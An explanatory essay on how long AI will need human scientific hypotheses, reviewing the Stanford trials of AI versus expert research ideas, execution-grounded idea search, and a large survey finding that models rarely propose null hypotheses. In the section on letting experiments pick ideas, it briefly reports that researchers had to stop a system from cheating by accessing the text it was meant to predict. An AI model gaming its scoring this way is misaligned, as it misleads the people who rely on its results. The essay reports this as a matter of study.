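# How long advanced AI would still need human scientific hypotheses

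## What it means for AI to need human hypotheses

A *hypothesis* is a proposed answer to a scientific question that evidence could count for or against. Only people proposed hypotheses until the 1960s, when computer programs began to do some of this work. *Language models*, which are AI systems trained on text that produce text, code and plans, now propose hypotheses in large numbers. How long AI will still need human hypotheses depends on how AI develops and on what "need" means. Saying that AI needs them can mean at least four different things, which could stop being true years apart.

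The question matters for AI safety because nobody yet has a reliable method of *alignment*, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Some people hope that an AI that needs human ideas would have a reason to keep people safe even if its aims were wrong. Others hope that people will keep some influence over AI as long as they supply it with ideas. Both hopes depend on AI continuing to need human ideas.

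### The five steps of research

Research has five steps: choosing a question, proposing a hypothesis, designing a test, running the test and judging the result. For example, a researcher might ask what could relieve Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson hypothesized that fish oil would help. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recounts how he connected separate bodies of literature on fish oil, blood thickness and Raynaud's syndrome, although no publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome.

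In a simple test, researchers would give half of a group of patients fish oil and the other half a similar-looking oil, without telling anyone which was which. After some weeks, they would measure how long each patient's hands could stand the cold. Running the test means finding patients, handing out capsules for months and dealing with dropouts. Judging the result means deciding whether the fish-oil group lasted longer than chance would explain and, if so, whether the reason was thinner blood or some other effect of fish oil.

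A *research idea* is a hypothesis or method together with a plan for testing it. *Ideation* is producing research ideas, and *execution* is carrying out the experiments or analysis they require. *Research taste* is the ability to tell in advance which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. A search like Swanson's can turn up many unconnected pairs of topics, most of them of no medical interest, and it takes research taste to decide which pair deserves a trial.

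Machines can already do several of the steps in a row. Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes, formed competing hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to tell them apart, and revised the probability it assigned to each hypothesis, though people had chosen the domain. More recent systems are mostly built on language models. Some use *reasoning models*, language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and many run as *agents*, language models that use tools and act over many steps without needing a prompt for each. King grades such systems on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system runs the whole experimental loop within a question people have fixed. At level 4, it sets its own smaller questions within a field people have chosen, and at level 5, it identifies the important problems itself. An AI could therefore stop needing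 human hypotheses while people still chose every question.

### Four meanings of "need"

**AI cannot produce the idea.** On this view, only people can have certain kinds of ideas. The view has a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes how the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell divided discovery into three parts: a "happy thought", the work of binding known facts together under it, and its verification. Whewell held that the last two follow methods but that no rule leads to the happy thought. This doesn't rule out a machine having one, even though machines run on rules. Whewell meant that nobody can write down a recipe for discovery, and a language model doesn't work from such a recipe any more than a scientist does.

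In August 2026, King defended the milder claim that AI systems rarely invent new experimental technologies, rebuild the concepts of a field or decide for themselves which problems are important. One clear counterexample would refute the stronger claim that they cannot do these things, though people may argue for years about whether a given case is clear.

**The best human ideas are better.** Here AI can produce ideas of every kind, but people still produce the finest. Averages matter little, because a laboratory can throw its bad ideas away. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, set out the three things that determine the quality of the best idea in a batch: how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how widely they vary. If quality follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *n* ideas has an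 expected quality of

μ + σ·m(*n*),

where m(*n*) is 0 for a single idea, about 1.5 for ten, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. A source whose average idea is a full standard deviation worse can thus draw level by offering a hundred ideas against ten.

Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 product ideas from business students with 200 from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, by asking young adults how likely they were to buy each product. The students' ideas averaged 40% on the purchase scale, and the two batches of AI ideas averaged 46% and 49%, with a similar spread. Of the top 40 ideas, 35 came from the AI. This result applies only loosely to science, because shoppers can judge a product for college students far better than anyone can judge an untested hypothesis. The formula applies better, and it includes the number of ideas. AI could therefore end the need for human hypotheses just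 by generating enough ideas, even if its average idea didn't improve, as long as someone could find the best one.

**Human ideas add something to the AI's.** This is *complementarity*, in which people and AI together do better than AI alone would with the same resources. The comparison holds resources equal because the money for a researcher's salary could buy computing power instead. A human idea can pass this test without being better than the AI's ideas, as long as it is useful and different.

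Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, show that the quality of hypotheses can vary separately from how much they differ from one another. They asked 73 social scientists, 60 of them doctoral students, and 25 language models to predict which features of an academic paper, such as the share of women among its authors, are associated with whether it discusses racial or gender inequality. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with a statistical analysis of the papers, and 0 meant no better than chance.

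| Task on racial inequality | Average person | Average model | All people pooled | All models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Pairs of features acting together | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |

On single features, the average person and the average model did equally well, but pooling helped people much more because their errors differed and partly cancelled out, while the models tended to make the same ones. People kept this advantage when the two crowds were the same size. On pairs of features, the models were far ahead individually and stayed ahead after pooling, although the gap after pooling could be due to chance. Li and colleagues predict that several people plus one strong AI would beat either group alone, but they did not test a mixed crowd, so they found one ingredient of complementarity but have not yet demonstrated it.

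Experiments in which people work with AI are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on many kinds of task. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Their 2024 analysis, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found that combining the two improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger and reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

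Those losses may not extend to hypotheses, because adding a hypothesis to a list does little harm if whoever sorts the list can discard it, whereas overruling a better judge makes the decision worse. Vaccaro and colleagues did find better results where people and AI split a task between them, though it isn't clear from their data whether the split was the cause. People stop contributing new ideas once the AI's ideas vary enough to cover theirs. Terwiesch and colleagues saw this begin with product ideas. As the number of AI ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, they came to cover nearly as much ground as the human ideas, but the AI still had trouble reaching some areas that people had explored.

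**People are worse at everything but still worth employing.** The reason is *comparative advantage*, which means giving up less of other work to produce something, even when worse at it in absolute terms. Suppose that in a day an AI can produce either 100 hypotheses or 1,000 data analyses, and a researcher either one hypothesis or two analyses. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up ten analyses for each hypothesis, while the researcher gives up only two. The pair therefore get more done if the researcher thinks up hypotheses. With different numbers, the researcher might do better to run the analyses. Comparative advantage gives people something to do, but that may not be proposing hypotheses.

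The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what such work would be worth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, science included, if given enough computing power. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power spent on the work and α is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of labour. A person who does the work frees α units of computing power for other uses, and where AI does the same work, the person's wage settles at the value of those units. It stays above zero. The model also separates two dates that are easy to run together: the date when AI becomes able to do a task, and the possibly much later date when computing power is plentiful enough to be worth spending on it.

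A wage above zero may still be too low to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes this point in response to people who find comparative advantage reassuring, and estimates a roughly one in three chance that human wages in general will fall below subsistence within 20 years. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) states that for a person to stay employed, their pay must reflect their productivity relative to AI and the cost of computing power, and still match what they could get elsewhere. In this sense, the need for human hypotheses ends when the computing power a person saves is worth less than the person costs.

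How soon laboratories stop paying people for hypotheses depends on the price of chips and energy as much as on the quality of the ideas that people or AI produce. If computing power stays scarce, a laboratory might keep paying people for hypotheses that its AI could have produced unaided. If computing power becomes cheap, the job could disappear soon after AI learns to do it. It could even disappear while people still occasionally have ideas that AI would have missed, if those ideas are too rare to justify paying people to come up with them.

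### Why untested ideas are hard to score

Finding out which of these needs still holds requires comparing human ideas with AI ideas, but most comparisons score untested ideas. A reviewer who read Swanson's hypothesis in 1986 could check that it was new, estimate the cost of a trial and say whether the mechanism sounded reasonable, but could not know whether fish oil worked.

The qualities reviewers can judge in a research idea, such as its novelty, are poor guides to whether it will work. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on machine-learning research competitions, in which ratings of a method's novelty had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well the method performed. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), researchers carried out ideas that reviewers had already scored. The AI ideas lost their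 lead over the human ones, and scores before and after were mostly only weakly related.

Elaborate writing makes theories harder to judge. In the study by Li and colleagues, the models' theories were two or three times as long as the human ones and contained more causal links. Raters who did not know the source preferred the models' theories. Theories with more words and more links tended to get higher ratings, but their predictions were not more accurate.

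Many studies save money by using an *AI judge*, a language model that scores ideas or papers in place of human reviewers. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports that AI judges give scores close to human ones but rank ideas differently, and that one judge favoured AI-assisted proposals when human reviewers did not. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that AI judges also favour AI hypotheses when rating novelty. Using a judge with this bias would make human ideas seem unnecessary too early. Agreement with human raters does not guarantee that an AI judge is reliable either. In a study by Li and colleagues, the AI judge and human raters scored theories similarly (a correlation of 0.82), but the theories' complexity had little to do with their accuracy.

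### How many ideas, and who picks

Even with perfect scoring, it is unfair to compare the best of many tries with a single try. In a machine-learning engineering example from Zhang and colleagues, one AI system reached medal standard in 16.9% of cases with one attempt, but did so at least once in 34.1% of cases with eight. They raise the same issue about a well-known Stanford trial of research ideas, in which the AI side generated and filtered a large number of ideas while each human expert contributed one. That design is reasonable for finding out what a laboratory could get from an AI, since the ability to generate many ideas easily is part of what AI offers, but it is poor for finding out whether an AI's ideas are better than an expert's, idea for idea. Zhang and colleagues recommend that studies report how much generation and selection went into each side's entries.

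Selection can matter even when the ideas stay the same. In *IdeaReward* (2026), for each of 60 topics, several AI systems picked the best of the same seven AI-generated ideas, and two human experts compared the picks. Excluding ties, the experts preferred the picks of a model trained to score research ideas over those of an older scoring model 81.6% of the time. They preferred them over the picks of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose language model, 63.3% of the time, a lead that could be due to chance.

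When a human expert picks one AI idea out of a hundred, the choice relies on the expert's research taste. If that idea then beats the human ideas, the result doesn't show whether the AI could have identified its best idea without the expert.

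## The Stanford trials of AI and expert research ideas

The main controlled evidence on whether AI or experts have better research ideas comes from two linked trials at Stanford University. In 2024, experts judged AI ideas more novel than human ideas, without knowing which were which. In 2025, other researchers carried out some of the same ideas, and the AI ideas were no longer rated higher.

Both trials covered only *prompting* research, a part of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Prompting research looks for ways to word or sequence the instructions to a language model so that it does a task better. Prompting ideas suit a trial because they need little computing power, so one person can test one in a few months.

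### The 2024 trial: rating ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers through online groups, social media and a conference. All had published at least one paper at a major AI venue. Forty-nine of them, mostly doctoral students, wrote one idea each, and 79 reviewed ideas. Twenty-four people did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea. The writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. They earned $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five ideas reviewers liked best.

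Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving factual accuracy, and the AI system supplied an idea on the same topic. As a result, neither side could gain an advantage by picking more attractive topics.

The AI system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from June 2024. For each topic it collected up to 120 relevant papers and then wrote 4,000 short ideas. It was instructed not to repeat itself but often did. Si and colleagues used software to measure how similar each idea was to the earlier ones and discarded the near-copies, which left about 200. New ideas became rarer as the system went on, so running it for longer would have added little. By the formula for the best of *n* ideas, the best of 4,000 separate ideas should be about 3.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 200 about 2.7 above.

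The system then ranked the remaining ideas in a five-round tournament. In each round, the model compared pairs of ideas with similar records. To check this method, Si and colleagues gave the model pairs of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, one accepted and one rejected. The model picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time.

Reviewers saw three groups of 49 ideas: the experts' ideas, the AI ideas the system ranked highest, and AI ideas Si picked by hand from the same pool. Only 17 ideas appeared in both AI groups, so Si's judgment of which ideas were best often differed from the system's ranking.

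All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones did no better than guessing. But the AI proposals were longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones. The extra length may have helped them, since raters in the study by Li and colleagues preferred longer theories.

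The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, scoring each idea from 1 to 10. The experts' ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, the system's top-ranked ideas 5.64 and the hand-picked AI ideas 5.81. Both AI leads were statistically significant, meaning they were unlikely to arise by chance alone, and remained so when Si and colleagues counted each idea once or each reviewer once. The top-ranked AI ideas also scored higher on excitement, but that lead was not significant when each idea counted once. They did not clearly differ from the experts' ideas in feasibility, expected effectiveness or overall quality.

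The hand-picked AI ideas scored highest overall, at 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the system's own picks and 4.68 for the experts' ideas. Their lead over the experts' ideas was statistically significant in two of the three analyses. This suggests that a person's research taste improved the AI's output, although Si and colleagues tested each AI group only against the experts.

Reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and compared one half's top and bottom quarters of proposals with the other half's scores. The two halves matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement on the same measure was 71.9% for conference papers with finished experiments. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so an exciting proposal could score well even if it would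 be hard to carry out.

Some of the AI's lead on novelty may have come from borrowing that reviewers missed. Nobody asked the reviewers to look for copying, although 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents, and the experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it.

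### The 2025 trial: carrying the ideas out

For the second trial, Si and colleagues recruited researchers to turn the ideas into finished projects. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether it came from an expert or the AI. If they had chosen their own ideas, they might have taken the better ones and left the worse ones untested. Forty-three researchers finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones. They had three months, worked about 103 hours each, and handed in their code and a short paper. Then 58 experts, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

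The researchers could change details of the experiments, such as which dataset to use, but not the method. Both groups made about three changes per project. The people working on human ideas spent longer on them (113 hours versus 94), and those working on AI ideas knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers found the two groups equally faithful to the original ideas and rated their code the same.

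A further 23 recruits never finished. Si and colleagues attribute all but one of these dropouts to personal reasons, and the other to an idea that was too vague to use. The stated reasons don't suggest that people abandoned weak ideas more often in one group than in the other, which could have distorted the comparison with this many dropouts.

The table shows the average scores of the same ideas before and after the work.

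| Score (1–10) | AI before | AI after | Human before | Human after | Extra fall for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 | 1.35 |

Effectiveness is the most telling row, because it sets a forecast against a result. Before the work, reviewers scored how well they expected each method to perform, and afterwards they scored how well it had performed. With an extra decimal place, the calculation is

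(6.003 − 4.125) − (4.833 − 4.782) = 1.878 − 0.051 = 1.827.

Scores for the AI ideas fell by almost two points, while scores for the human ideas hardly changed. The extra drop for AI ideas was statistically significant on all four measures, even when each idea was counted only once.

### Why the direct comparison is less certain

Once the projects were finished, the human ideas scored higher than the AI ideas on every measure. When Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews as independent, the human lead was statistically significant on everything except novelty. They then averaged the reviews of each project, which left 43 data points, and none of the differences was significant. For effectiveness, the p-value (roughly, the chance of seeing so large a difference if there were no real one) was 0.27, above the usual limit of 0.05.

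The count by project is the one to trust. Four reviewers of a failed project will mostly mark it down for the same failure, so their reviews are not evidence of four failures. If each project has *m* reviews, and scores for the same project have a correlation of ρ, then the true standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the result) is about

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

times as large as it seems when every review counts separately.

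If each review is treated as independent, human ideas led AI ideas on effectiveness by 0.72 points, with a standard error of about 0.30. The lead was 2.4 times its standard error, and about two is normally enough for statistical significance. But each project had about 4.2 reviews. If the correlation between reviews of the same project (ρ) were 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.49, and the lead would be only 1.5 times as large as that. A firm answer would have required more projects rather than more reviews of each one.

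The extra fall for AI ideas is easier to detect than the gap in final scores, probably mainly because it is larger. On effectiveness, it combines the 1.17 points by which the AI ideas led before the work with the 0.66 points by which they trailed afterwards. Si and colleagues' explanation is that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the differences in quality between ideas, but the earlier scores were mostly poor predictors of the later ones. The trial is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas compared with the human ones, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

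Even 1.83 points probably overstates how much further the AI ideas fell. The 24 AI ideas in the second trial started with unusually high effectiveness scores, averaging 6.00 compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the first trial. The 19 human ideas started low, at 4.83 compared with 5.10 for all 49. Unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average on a second rating, whoever had the idea. Measured from the averages in the full 2024 trial, the AI ideas start only about 0.4 points ahead and fall about 1.1 points further than the human ideas.

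### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Reviewers of untested ideas often had to assume that the method would work. One wrote that the value of an AI idea for reducing bias was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Once the experiments were done, reviewers relied heavily on the results. For example, one reviewer gave an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low score because it did not clearly beat a basic prompt asking the model for empathy.

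They also found faults that they could in principle have spotted from the proposals. One AI project compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, another measured success differently from earlier work, and a third needed a lot of computing power. Before the projects were carried out, reviewers had almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons, high costs and the possibility that a method might not work elsewhere.

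Six of the 24 AI proposals called for people to judge the results, often experts or native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. None of the 19 human ideas needed this change. One of the six AI ideas had earned high marks for excitement largely because it would involve native speakers, and a later reviewer criticized the project for having no human judges. When Si and colleagues repeated their analysis without these six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

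A later experiment also shows how far judgments based on text alone can differ from researchers' choices. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026), a judge compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. The judge saw only the text and preferred the rewrite in ten cases. Some of those rewrites might have worked better, but the judge could not tell that from the text.

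### How far the result carries

Researchers in the 2025 trial could not change an idea's method, which kept the comparison fair but made the projects unlike normal research. Li and Chen traced the history of eight research projects and found that in each one, a result or paper had led the researchers to change a specific part of the idea. The 2025 trial therefore measured how good the ideas were as first written. It can't show whether researchers who were free to revise them would have rescued more of the AI ideas or more of the human ones.

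**Each expert gave one idea, and not their best.** Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea during the study. On average, the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on, only slightly better than their median. The AI ideas came from the top of a ranked list. This objection makes the 2025 result more striking, because the AI ideas lost their lead over fairly ordinary human ones. The experts' best ideas would presumably have done better still. Si and colleagues planned to check this with a preregistered comparison of AI ideas and papers accepted at a major conference.

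**Prompting is a narrow subject.** Si and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to ideas that need large-scale training or data collection, or to fields outside AI. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated economics papers with human ones and finds the human papers ahead by 2.23 standard deviations on idea quality and 0.90 on execution. This suggests that the weakness of AI ideas is not limited to prompting. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because people carried out the AI ideas at Stanford, while the AI produced the whole paper in the economics study.

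The Stanford trials used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now more than two years old, and newer models write ideas that score much higher. On *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of scientific ideation, Claude Opus 5 scores 7.14 and GPT-4o, another 2024 model, scores 4.37. But the AI ideas at Stanford also scored high until somebody tried them, so a better score on an ideation test does not prove that newer models' ideas would work better in practice.

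Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 trial with 2026 models. The closest study is *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which experts compared proposals from recent language models with papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers on presentation and fell furthest behind on expected success. In 2024, by contrast, reviewers had expected the AI ideas to work at least as well as the human ones.

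That doesn't mean AI ideas have become worse. Published papers are much harder to beat than ideas written within ten days, because researchers have usually dropped or repaired whatever failed. Some of the models that Zhong and colleagues used were also small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Their reviewers were also predicting success, which the Stanford reviewers had done badly. Like the 2024 system, newer models do seem to have a narrower range of ideas than people. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) found this in nine models.

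### Letting experiments pick the ideas

If nobody can tell from a proposal whether an idea will work, one solution is to try many ideas and keep those that succeed. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this without human researchers running the experiments. One language model proposes ideas for improving an existing program. A model then writes the code, and a cluster of computers runs it and returns a score.

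They gave the system two problems. The first was to improve a method for training a small language model to solve mathematics problems, within a fixed time. The second was to train another small model to predict text to a set standard as quickly as possible. The system could run most of the ideas it received. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the code for its own ideas, 84% ran successfully on the mathematics problem and 90% on the speed problem.

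The search ran for ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round on the mathematics problem and 80 on the speed problem. After each round, the model was given earlier ideas and their scores. It wrote some of the next ideas by combining those that had beaten the original program, and others by trying something completely different. Early rounds used the two methods equally, and later rounds relied more on combining.

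| Problem | Original program | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (accuracy, higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training speed (minutes, lower is better) | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

On mathematics, the human result came from the best student in a Stanford graduate course that assigned the same problem. The AI's lead of 0.6 points is too small to mean much, but matching the best student is a respectable result. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which produced the winning entry, found in the first rounds that a simpler training rule worked better than the standard one. It then adjusted the settings around that rule, which contributed a lot to the result. On training speed, the best entry on a public leaderboard was more than nine times as fast as the AI's.

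Using the results of earlier experiments helped the system find better ideas than it would have found through many attempts alone. On the speed problem, Si and colleagues found that three rounds of search with GPT-5 did significantly better than generating the same number of ideas without feedback. With more rounds, only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving steadily, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 soon stopped making much progress.

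This changes what we can conclude from the 2025 trial. An AI that overrates its own ideas can still find good ones if testing them takes few resources and a computer can score the results, because a bad idea then wastes only some computing time. No reviewer has to pick out the best idea in advance. People still chose the problems, the original programs and the measures of success. They also had to stop the system from cheating, because early versions of the speed experiment several times gave the model access to the text it was supposed to predict.

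Few sciences can test ideas this easily. The speed search tested 800 ideas, but nobody could run 800 clinical trials to find the best of 800 hypotheses like Swanson's. Even in AI research, an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and Si and colleagues did not test whether their winning ideas would work on larger models. Where testing is slow or expensive, someone still has to choose which ideas to try, and the 2025 trial shows how unreliable that choice can be.

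A more ambitious approach is to train a model on the results to produce better ideas. Si and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-30B, an open model, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. On the mathematics problem, the average score of the model's ideas rose from 25% to 34%, counting ideas that failed to run as zero, but the best idea in each round did not improve.

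During training, the model spent less time thinking and increasingly proposed simple changes that reliably worked, because complicated ideas more often failed to run and so received no reward. On the speed problem, two simple changes accounted for 51 of its 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 of 128 near the end. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer ideas and penalizing similar ones, but saw no clear improvement in early tests.

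## The survey of 6,749 scientists on AI hypotheses

The Stanford trials covered one small part of AI research, while a larger study extends the evidence to biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Honglin Bao, James Evans and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had proposed for the questions in the scientists' papers. The team also compared the AI hypotheses with the scientists' own. The models almost never predicted that an effect would be absent, and only reasoning models produced hypotheses as varied as the scientists'.

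### How the survey worked

Bao and colleagues started with 121,640 recent preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them. About two-thirds were in biology and a fifth in medicine, with the rest in the social sciences and chemistry. The researchers left out the main preprint site for computing and mathematics because its papers are common in AI training data, so models might have repeated their hypotheses from memory.

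A language model extracted the background facts, the question addressed (the "puzzle") and the authors' own hypotheses from each paper. Software then discarded any background or puzzle containing a sentence too close in meaning to those hypotheses. Next, each of 26 models from eight companies received the background and puzzle and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. People had already chosen every question, so the study tests only whether AI can propose answers.

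Of the 112,101 scientists who received an invitation, 6,749 took part. After a short test on how to use the scales, each scientist saw five AI hypotheses based on their own paper. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (whether an experiment could test it) and probability of being true. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to study it in a new paper. After removing careless and incomplete responses, Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

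Fewer than 5% of the invited scientists gave usable ratings. They closely resembled the other invitees in field, career length, publications, citations and earlier work involving AI. Nobody could check whether the two groups had similar opinions of AI, and some invitees felt strongly enough to answer the invitation with abuse or praise.

The five hypotheses were the ones that differed most from one another, not those most likely to be good. The ratings therefore describe a broad sample of the models' output, whereas a laboratory would keep only the best. The models are also old now. The newest, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, date from 2025, and each had one attempt, with no chance to revise its answer.

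### The missing null hypotheses

A *null hypothesis* is a claim that an effect, relationship or difference is absent. Most studies include one as a formality. Researchers testing whether fish oil relieves Raynaud's syndrome, for example, would try to reject the claim that it gives no relief. Bao and colleagues counted only *substantive* null hypotheses, where the researchers expect to find no effect.

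One example concerns how the mix of political views in people's social media feeds over about six months relates to their feelings about the opposing party. The human researchers predicted that changing the mix would make no difference, because hostility between parties comes from stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing views would reduce hostility. The reasoning model o3 predicted that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

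The human authors proposed a substantive null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, much more often than any model did. The table gives the numbers for some of the models, based on a random sample of 10,000 papers.

| Source | Papers with a null hypothesis, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Human authors | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 2 |
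| o3 (reasoning model) | 2 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 1 |

In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. The best single model, Ministral 3B, proposed one in 1.85% of these cases. Giving models the paper's introduction and literature review made no consistent difference, and systems that could search the web did no better. The gap was similar for journal articles published in 2026, which the models are very unlikely to have seen in training.

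The counts behind this finding come from software that classified the text, not from the thousands of scientists credited in the paper's title. The survey never asked the scientists about null hypotheses. The project began with a broader question, and its invitation described a study of "The Capabilities and Potential of AI for Automating Scientific Idealization". In a pilot, 241 of 400 scientists were at least content with the AI ideas. The paper's main claim is now that AI "rarely says no", meaning that it seldom predicts that an effect is absent or rejects a weak idea.

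### Why models propose so few

Bao and colleagues suggest several causes. Journals seldom publish null results, so training text contains few of them, and rare patterns may become rarer still as a model compresses what it has learned. Another possible cause is the later stage of training, which teaches models to follow instructions and give answers people like, and can make them too agreeable.

To test the last explanation, they compared three *base models*, which have not been through that later stage, with versions that have. If later training were the main cause, the base models should propose many more null hypotheses. Two of them did. The trained version of Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer than its base model, and the trained version of Ministral-3B proposed 91% fewer. But the trained version of OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. Bao and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern, which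 is fair with only three pairs, though the two large drops suggest that later training matters for some models.

The instructions, which called for "publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses, may also have discouraged the models from predicting null results, since journals rarely publish them. Bao and colleagues varied the background material but do not report trying different instructions.

The human authors also had an advantage, because their hypotheses came from finished papers and researchers sometimes write a hypothesis after seeing the results. Someone whose experiment found no effect, for example, could present that as the prediction. Bao and colleagues accept that the human authors had experience and early results that the models lacked.

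Models, like people, can produce null hypotheses. For one puzzle about fruit flies, Gemma 3 12B proposed that gut bacteria have no effect on lifespan once the flies absorb the same nutrients, while the human hypothesis was that the effect depends on diet. Any model can negate a claim, but it is harder to know which effects a field expects to find and which of those expectations are wrong.

Bao and colleagues argue that this knowledge rarely gets published because failed experiments and abandoned approaches stay in notebooks and conversations. If they are right, people will keep an advantage until AI systems get access to those records. But if the instructions are the main cause of the advantage, rewording them could remove much of it. The study can't show which explanation matters more.

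It is also unclear how much science would lose if AI proposed few null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues argue that some of science's deepest claims are about absence, and cite the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign of the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light. But Michelson and Morley had expected to detect it. Experiments can reveal an absence that nobody predicted, so such an AI could still help produce important null results.

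To look for wider effects, Bao and colleagues analysed 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AI editing alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because null statements remained just as common when a model polished 100,000 older abstracts. AI hypotheses don't obviously explain the early part of the rise either, since many papers published in 2023 must have reported studies designed before ChatGPT existed.

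### How varied the hypotheses were

The AI system in the Stanford trial often repeated itself. Similarly, Bao and colleagues found that models that do not reason at length tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. Hypotheses from different companies' models were as similar as those from the same company's models, so a researcher would gain little variety by asking models from several companies.

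To measure how far apart two ideas were, Bao and colleagues used software that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b** is

(**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower the more their directions differ.

Hypotheses about the same puzzle will look alike because they share its vocabulary. Bao and colleagues therefore subtracted the embedding of the background and puzzle from that of each hypothesis, to measure how far and in what direction the hypothesis departed from the question. They reduced these measures to two or three dimensions and calculated how widely each model's hypotheses were spread. By one method, the average spread was 0.15 for reasoning models and 0.09 for the others. Other methods also showed a wider spread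 for reasoning models, and their spread did not differ significantly from that of the human authors.

This is weaker than showing that reasoning models are as varied as people. A real difference can fail to reach statistical significance, especially with only seven reasoning models. For some of their other findings, Bao and colleagues tested whether any difference was small enough to ignore, but they report no such test here. Embeddings also capture only part of how two hypotheses differ. For example, a hypothesis and its opposite may use nearly the same words and so have similar embeddings.

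The measure also compares hypotheses across thousands of papers. It shows that a single reasoning model can vary its approach from one puzzle to the next about as much as thousands of separate authors do, but not that the model could give a hundred different answers to one puzzle.

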